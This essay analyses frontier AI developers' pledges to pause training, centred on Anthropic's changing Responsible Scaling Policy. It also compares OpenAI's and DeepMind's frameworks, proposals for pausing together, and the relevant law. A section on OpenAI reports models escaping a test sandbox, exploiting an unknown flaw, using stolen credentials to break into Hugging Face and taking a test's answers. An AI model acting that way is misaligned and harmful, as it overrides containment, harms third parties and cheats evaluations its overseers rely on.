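Training more capable models is a frontier developer's main business, so a promise to stop training is more like Smith & Wesson's or Axon's restraint than Microsoft's. Anthropic made the most explicit such promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, after 2.4 years, without ever having had to stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written down when they might stop, and both have reserved the option to reconsider if rivals continue.

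### The pause promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required tighter security for the model's weights and tighter controls on its use.

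Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Test each model for signs of the next level whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and also every three months.
2. Set the tests to go off early, with a sixfold margin of effective compute, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests.
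3. If a test went off and the next level's security was ready, switch it on and continue training.
4. If the security was not ready, pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
5. If the danger was real, stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put its security in place.

If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

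Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause. In a footnote, it said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose one. It made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would be useful for stopping it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

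Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

Anthropic never presented the policy as permanent. The board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, as long as Anthropic published each change before acting on it. But the company expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests.

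### The competitor clause of 2024

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on October 15, 2024, contained a much wider exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate them.

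The 2023 exception required a clearly bad actor and an imminent global catastrophe. The new one required only a careless rival whose actions posed a serious risk to the world, which reversed the reasoning of the 2023 footnote. Yet Anthropic put the new exception in a footnote too, and left it out of the changelog's list of the most notable changes. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

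Anthropic still promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that required level 3 security, the company would pause until that security was in place. The new governance section included drills for a pause, but the earlier promise about finances was gone. That omission looks more important now that the company has agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

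A coder who counts any narrowing of the promise as its end would record the promise as lasting 1.1 years. Anthropic never used the competitor clause, so a coder who looks only at conduct would ignore it.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic has reached the point of needing level 3 safeguards once. It activated them for the relevant models in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk of biological misuse was low. It admitted that it could not show the risk was high either. Its models passed most of the quick tests, and a larger laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. To meet the standard, the company developed classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It later judged the burden on its operations reasonable.

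This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The model was untested and its danger uncertain, so Anthropic could have assumed it was safe. But because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to pause, so the episode shows only that it would accept a moderate burden.

The company had also made the rules somewhat easier to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two changes from that spring in its changelog. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below, saying this added unnecessary complexity. On May 14 it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the weights.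 That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it had to certify that it met the standard.

Anthropic had disclosed smaller lapses in October 2024, when it said it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause if it could not meet future requirements.

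Anthropic mainly blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic said that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do rather than anything they had done, whereas the distillers kept their broadcasting ban until Seagram had broken it. Anthropic already had a clause that would have let it lower its safeguards if the situation it feared arose. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why it needed to rewrite the policy in February 2026.

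The company's other reasons explain the timing better. It had found its own thresholds hard to apply. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on much the same subject that day, so it was not avoiding that work. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

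Unclear thresholds can also tempt a company to mislead itself. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that admitting a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it.

The next set of safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat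 the purpose.

Together, these reasons suggest that Anthropic expected the promise to become very burdensome fairly soon, and withdrew it before that happened. Smith & Wesson's agreement similarly lapsed before its hardest terms came due. Anthropic's pledge lasted 2.4 years, counting to the date the company openly withdrew it, and was tested only mildly, in May 2025. The main cause of the withdrawal was competition, by the company's own account, though the competition was anticipated. The cost of the next safeguards was a close second.

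### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it plans to keep its level 3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it lists defenses against theft by governments only as a recommendation for the industry.

Two kinds of document replaced much of the old system. The first is a Risk Report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and must cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra dangers. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report.

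The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic described as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching research projects on ambitious security measures and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal required it to reach a stated level of safety.

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay "highly capable" models, which could greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. These promises depend on what the company knows about its competitors.

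| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has the risk contained | Delay as needed to match them |
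| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others but is not in the policy. It matters most for judging whether a developer would stop while its competitors continue. The first promise also covers less than it seems to. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

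The second promise resembles the conditional one from the two-company example, in which a cautious company stops if its rival does. To act on it, Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards, and it acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Williams and Freund describe the overall change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if others did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

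### Versions 3.1 to 3.3

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on April 2, gives two tests for whether a model can automate AI research. One is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, for reasons that plausibly include automation. This second test concerns the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. If a year's progress would normally equal a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate would make it equal an 81-fold increase.

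By late 2026 this threshold may have been close. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds similar to the second test. But METR measured performance on well-specified tasks and compared it with the previous year, not with what it would have been without AI's help.

In the same version, Anthropic said it could still pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, although it had given up its duty to do so. Version 3.2, from April 29, let the Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Until then, the policy had required such a review only for a highly capable model whose public report left out significant information. Version 3.3, from May 26, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and made smaller changes to the reporting rules, but like the previous two versions,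 it did not restore the promise to pause.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make future promises from Anthropic and other companies harder to believe. Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic's staff had told people. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, as Ulysses was bound to the mast when he passed the Sirens.

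In one public exchange, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, quoted the pause commitment in reply and wrote that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had been describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more. Thomas thinks the new policy is better, but wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and accepted a share of the blame. Thomas also disclosed that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Some people at the company were therefore considering replacing the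 promise for about thirteen months while the public still relied on it.

Anthropic defends the change by saying the policy was always open to revision, and the 2023 text supports this. The text also supports the company's critics, because in it Anthropic called its level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and said it expected most updates to be incremental. Removing the central promise was not an incremental change. There is no good evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model while its own rules required it to pause, and it changed those rules through the procedure it had published. The fairest description is that Anthropic followed the policy as written but did not meet an expectation that it had encouraged and benefited from.

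Some of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still answer for making a promise it could not keep. Thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change instead of quietly editing the policy just before a release.

Williams and Freund go further in Anthropic's favor. They thought from the start that the company was unlikely to pause, and they compare three things it could have done. It could have kept the promise and stopped, which Anthropic believed would make it fall behind and lose influence over safety. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause, which would have encouraged it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third,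 because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

This argument is convincing about the past, but the incentive Williams and Freund worry about remains. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the risk that others create. It now has to do so in a published report that its board and the Trust approve, which is an improvement, but the company writes the report itself. Williams and Freund also see drawbacks in the change. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk will have the same effect. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on the roadmap's goals.

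Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, warning that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise slowly, with no single point that sets off an alarm and prompts everyone to stop and look.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others promised

In May 2024, while Anthropic's original promise was still in force, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such policies.

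In the Seoul text, each company promised that, in the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. The text made no exception for competition, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had stayed below them. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with this promise, because it allows the company to proceed when it considers the overall risk high, as long as it explains why. Anthropic could reply that it is entitled to redefine its thresholds, but the promise commits it to little if it can do that whenever it likes.

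Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "high" capability in an area such as biology or hacking. If a model reaches the "critical" tier, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The company may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has built or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

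Google DeepMind promises less. When it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it said it would put development or release on hold, or take other steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said only that its response may include a hold. The company also wrote that its decision to follow the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

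| Text | When the company would stop | If rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Safeguards fall behind capability | Exception only in an extreme emergency |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risks stay above the company's own thresholds | No exception |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required security is not ready | May lower safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without them |
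| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May stop if safeguards are inadequate | May not follow the framework |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" tier | May lower safeguards, but must announce it and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It is clearly ahead, or all close rivals have the risk contained | No promise to stop |

OpenAI's promise is now the firmest made by any single company. Its competitor clause applies only if a rival has already built or released the dangerous model, while the clause Anthropic had in 2024 also applied if a rival was on track to do so.

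### An apparent test at OpenAI

OpenAI's promise may already have been tested. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were undergoing.

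Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached OpenAI's "critical" tier, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. For hacking, the tier roughly covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. One break-in is serious evidence of this ability, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that one victim is not "many".

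OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It said that it had never intended to release the model and that no model planned for upcoming release was involved. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Altman later said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted some work. If so, this is some of the best evidence that a frontier developer will stop something when its safeguards fail. But OpenAI did not say that its framework required it to stop, so outsiders can't tell whether it was keeping its promise or making a separate decision. The same difficulty arose with DuPont, which judged for itself whether the evidence on CFCs was good enough.

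### Restricted releases and delays

Anthropic has held models back in 2026 without a promise that required it. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered the model to selected organizations to find and fix such flaws. The new Responsible Scaling Policy had no category for hacking, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the earlier references to it. The decision to restrict the model therefore seems to have been made separately from the policy.

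This restriction cost Anthropic some sales, though the selected organizations and Anthropic's own staff could use the model. It did not include a pause in training, but it shows that a developer may hold back a finished product that customers want, at least for a while and when the danger is easy to demonstrate.

Some later interruptions were not voluntary. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divided access into tiers after US officials found that it had similar capabilities. Because these cases belong with legally required restraint, they don't show whether the companies would have stopped on their own. Anthropic's suspension does show that a leading developer can take its best models off the market for weeks and recover.

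The six-week delay Anthropic announced on November 30 comes closest to what it had promised in 2023, because it applied to pretraining. The company used the freedom it had spelled out in version 3.1. Thezvi had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks is short compared with the years the old policy's safeguards might have taken. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a limited cost than that it would stop for as long as its safeguards required.

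### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people at these companies were asking for a way to slow down that didn't require any one company to go first. The clearest example is the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, published in July. Thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By the evening of July 28, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with roughly 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count that took workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was absent.

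The signatories wanted the tools for slowing down, but they did not promise to slow down or ask anyone to do so immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". However, OpenAI's own framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches the critical tier, even if other developers continue.

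Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that intends to slow down only if others do has good reason to support such a statement, but so does one that wants to look responsible without giving anything up. Signing required almost no sacrifice from the companies, so a signature doesn't show which kind of company signed.

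On September 3, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and let third parties verify that each was complying. They did not mean it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

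Such a framework would address Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing its promise, since each company would stop only if the others did. Outside checks would supply the evidence that Anthropic's current policy requires. The framework would also raise antitrust questions. The White House accord, which followed later that month, did not commit its signatories to a common pace.

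## Whether the comparison with AI holds

The past pledges came from companies that sold guns, seeds, cameras and chemicals. A promise to pause AI development differs from theirs in ways that could make their record a misleading guide to whether a frontier developer would stop, and stay stopped, if the conditions it set for pausing were met while its rivals carried on. Most of the differences make such a pause less likely. A few make it more likely, though mainly when several developers pause together.

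### A pause halts the main business

Stopping training would halt a frontier developer's main business, whereas Amazon's moratorium restricted one feature of one product. This difference lowers the estimate, because all three past pledges that restricted a company's main business ended, even under late coding.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. They exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments for computing power.

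Thirteen years exaggerates the burden, because revenue is growing quickly and was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But Anthropic probably needs that growth to pay for the commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth slowed from about 144% a quarter to 47% and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for its share sale as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A long pause would interrupt that plan.

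The best reply is that a pause in training doesn't take current models off sale. Smith & Wesson lost more than a third of its sales in the year after it signed, whereas a developer could keep selling its existing models and use the idle computers to serve customers. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, enough for the company to survive a pause of some months. This reply is good for a pause of weeks but gets weaker as the pause goes on and customers find better models elsewhere, so the adjustment should grow with the length of the pause.

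### What six months costs

To measure AI progress, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

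A six-month pause therefore forgoes 6 / 3.6 = 1.7 doublings, or a little more than a threefold increase in task length. If two developers had models that could handle 27-hour tasks, about the longest that public models could then manage, and one paused for six months, the other's models would by then handle tasks of about 85 hours. The last column shows the result with the four-month doubling time from METR's earlier chart.

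| Length of pause | Doublings forgone | Rival's gain in task length | Gain if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times | 8 times |

By this measure, Anthropic's six-week delay cost it much less than a six-month pause would, so the delay is weak evidence of whether the company would accept the longer one.

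Tripling a model's task horizon doesn't triple the product's value. A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work, and most of METR's tasks involve software whose correctness a computer can test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. These limits reduce what a developer would lose by pausing but don't eliminate it, because developers also use programming to build their next models.

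A paused company might also catch up faster than the table suggests by copying methods that its rivals have shown to work. But it would lose some of the help that AI gives its own research. METR estimates a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The speed of AI development also complicates the comparison, because the record measures pledges in years. If new products and rivals' launches usually end pledges, an AI developer has more occasions to abandon one each year than a chemical company did. Anthropic's pause promise lasted 2.4 years, about a quarter of the nine-year median for the seven most comparable pledges under late coding. Elections, lawsuits and staff turnover don't speed up in the same way, so a year in AI shouldn't be counted as several years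 in another industry. But the risk that a pledge will end in a given year is probably higher in AI than in the older cases.

### When rivals fill the gap

Specialist companies were already selling face recognition to police when Amazon and Microsoft held back. A paused AI developer would also have rivals ready to take its customers. Much of this loss is already counted above under revenue and speed, so a forecaster who lowers their estimate separately for revenue, speed and rivals will end up too pessimistic.

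Substitutes also weaken the reason for pausing. Lundbeck wanted to keep its own drug out of execution chambers, and it could do that whatever other suppliers did. A developer that fears a catastrophe wants nobody to build the dangerous model, and it can't achieve that alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's research institute, which argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. A developer can therefore break a pause pledge while sincerely believing that it is acting responsibly, which would have been much harder for a drug maker.

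Companies don't always end a pledge when buyers can get substitutes elsewhere. Amazon and Microsoft kept theirs, but they saw some value in keeping their own products out of police hands even if police bought from other companies.

It also isn't obvious that a developer should continue just because it expects rivals to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the American lead over China is far too short for a domestic slowdown to make AI safe, but still wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Lifland would have research resume, slowly, only if negotiations fail.

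### Training runs are hard to see

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has started to train a model, whereas a reporter could check whether a shop sold Smith & Wesson handguns, and a farmer would notice seeds that never came up. This makes a promise to pause safer to break, which lowers the estimate. It also means that a list of known breaches will miss some.

A company can limit what even invited inspectors tell the public. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

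Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can verify a company's commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and if they are free to announce that a promised pause isn't happening, most of this adjustment disappears for Anthropic. Its rivals have only the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

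Employees are another safeguard. Many people would have to stay silent to keep a training run secret, and more than a thousand employees at these companies have publicly asked for a way to slow down.

### The company decides whether its trigger is met

Most of the past pledges took effect on the day they were announced, but an AI developer's pledge to pause takes effect only if the company concludes that its model is too dangerous or its safeguards too weak. DuPont's promise is the closest parallel because it also depended on the company's judgment of the evidence. Twenty days before DuPont accepted that evidence, its chairman denied that it was good enough.

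A developer can reach the convenient answer without being dishonest. Alaga and Schuett warn in *Coordinated pausing* that companies testing their own models may, intentionally or not, run the tests so that the models stay below the danger threshold. The evidence can also be ambiguous. METR reported that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain.

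This difference makes both an open breach and a real pause less likely, because a company that never finds its trigger met doesn't have to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The recorded durations measure how long promises stood, and a pause pledge could stand for decades without stopping anything. A forecaster who uses those durations therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that the company would admit its trigger had been met. This is probably the most important adjustment after the one for the threat to the main business.

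Some triggers would be hard for a developer to deny. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, so OpenAI could hardly treat the break-in as a disputed test result. A trigger that depends on a visible event deserves a smaller reduction than one that depends on how a company interprets its own tests.

### Reasons to expect more restraint

A dangerous model could hurt the company that builds it. Wrongful arrests and gun deaths harmed people outside the companies that made the products, but Anthropic warns its own investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,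 which is far more than the swarm's developer could pay.

OpenAI's conduct suggests this kind of danger does make companies stop. In September OpenAI said its agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a *Fortune* headline that ran alongside AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The headline doesn't establish how much training stopped or for how long. Still, two interruptions in about three months are a good reason to think a short pause after an alarming incident is more likely. They are a weaker reason to expect a long one, because a company that stops while its rivals continue is still exposed to a catastrophe that one of them causes.

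The leaders of these companies also say they want a slowdown. In September, the four largest developers took a position that Berkowitz described as safety before growth, "even at a cost". Anthropic's leaders would be hard to remove if they acted on this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' profits against the public interest. Ed Shultz had no such protection at Smith & Wesson, whose owner was trying to sell the company.

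But Anthropic's founders are also free to continue, and they have not promised to stop alone. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as saying that any pacing, apart from the embedded evaluators, has to happen across the industry. The institute, in an essay Felstead quotes, expects Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. These statements make a joint pause much more likely, but a unilateral one only slightly more likely.

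The small number of leading developers helps, since four companies are easier to persuade and watch than forty. The treaty on CFCs was easier to reach because a few producers made most of them. But Seagram ended the distillers' ban on broadcast advertising by itself, and Chinese developers have not joined any American arrangement. Like the leaders' statements, the small number of developers helps an agreement more than it helps one company's promise.

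### What the law enforces

People who relied on the older pledges usually could not enforce them, but three laws now give governments some power over AI developers' published safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether they are following the framework, and protects employees who report certain dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's framework under the law includes its promise to halt development at the "critical" tier, California could penalize the company for continuing.

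However, SB 53 does not require a framework to include a promise to pause, and it lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. The maximum fine is also tiny compared with the cost of stopping. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

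New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law and also leaves developers to set their own conditions for stopping. It requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. The Act also exempts research and development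 before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could police a training run.

Together these laws should raise the estimate modestly. They make it harder to break a written promise quietly, but they also give a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework.

Amodei has proposed stronger legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a law would also bind rivals, which would remove the main reason for breaking a pledge and make the pledge largely unnecessary.

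### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for developers to pause together in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
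4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety standard, which could be stricter than the test that caused the pause.

Under the proposal, developers would pause training, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research, so a pause could reduce revenue immediately. The proposal leaves open the difficult questions of how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as similar.

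The scheme could rest on anything from public pressure to a law. The antitrust column follows Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Who enforces it | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Companies can ignore it or choose easy tests | Low |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor with a separate contract with each company | Companies must trust the auditor's judgment | Medium |
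| Pausing agreement | The companies, through contractual penalties | A company can pay the penalty and continue | High |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | A legislature has to pass it | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor offers the best balance between what is desirable and what companies might accept. An auditor would address three of the problems above because it would see inside each company, decide whether a model had failed, and stop rivals at the same time. But if developers hired different auditors, lagging companies might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

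It is easy to agree that AI developers should pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should do so if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking every developer to pause for six months, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

### Why an agreement is legally risky

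Antitrust risk begins only when rivals agree, so a developer that breaks a unilateral pledge can't blame antitrust law. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without doing so. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

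Arguing that the pause is for safety might not help a company in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court might treat a catastrophic risk differently, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out, and could owe three times the damages if it lost.

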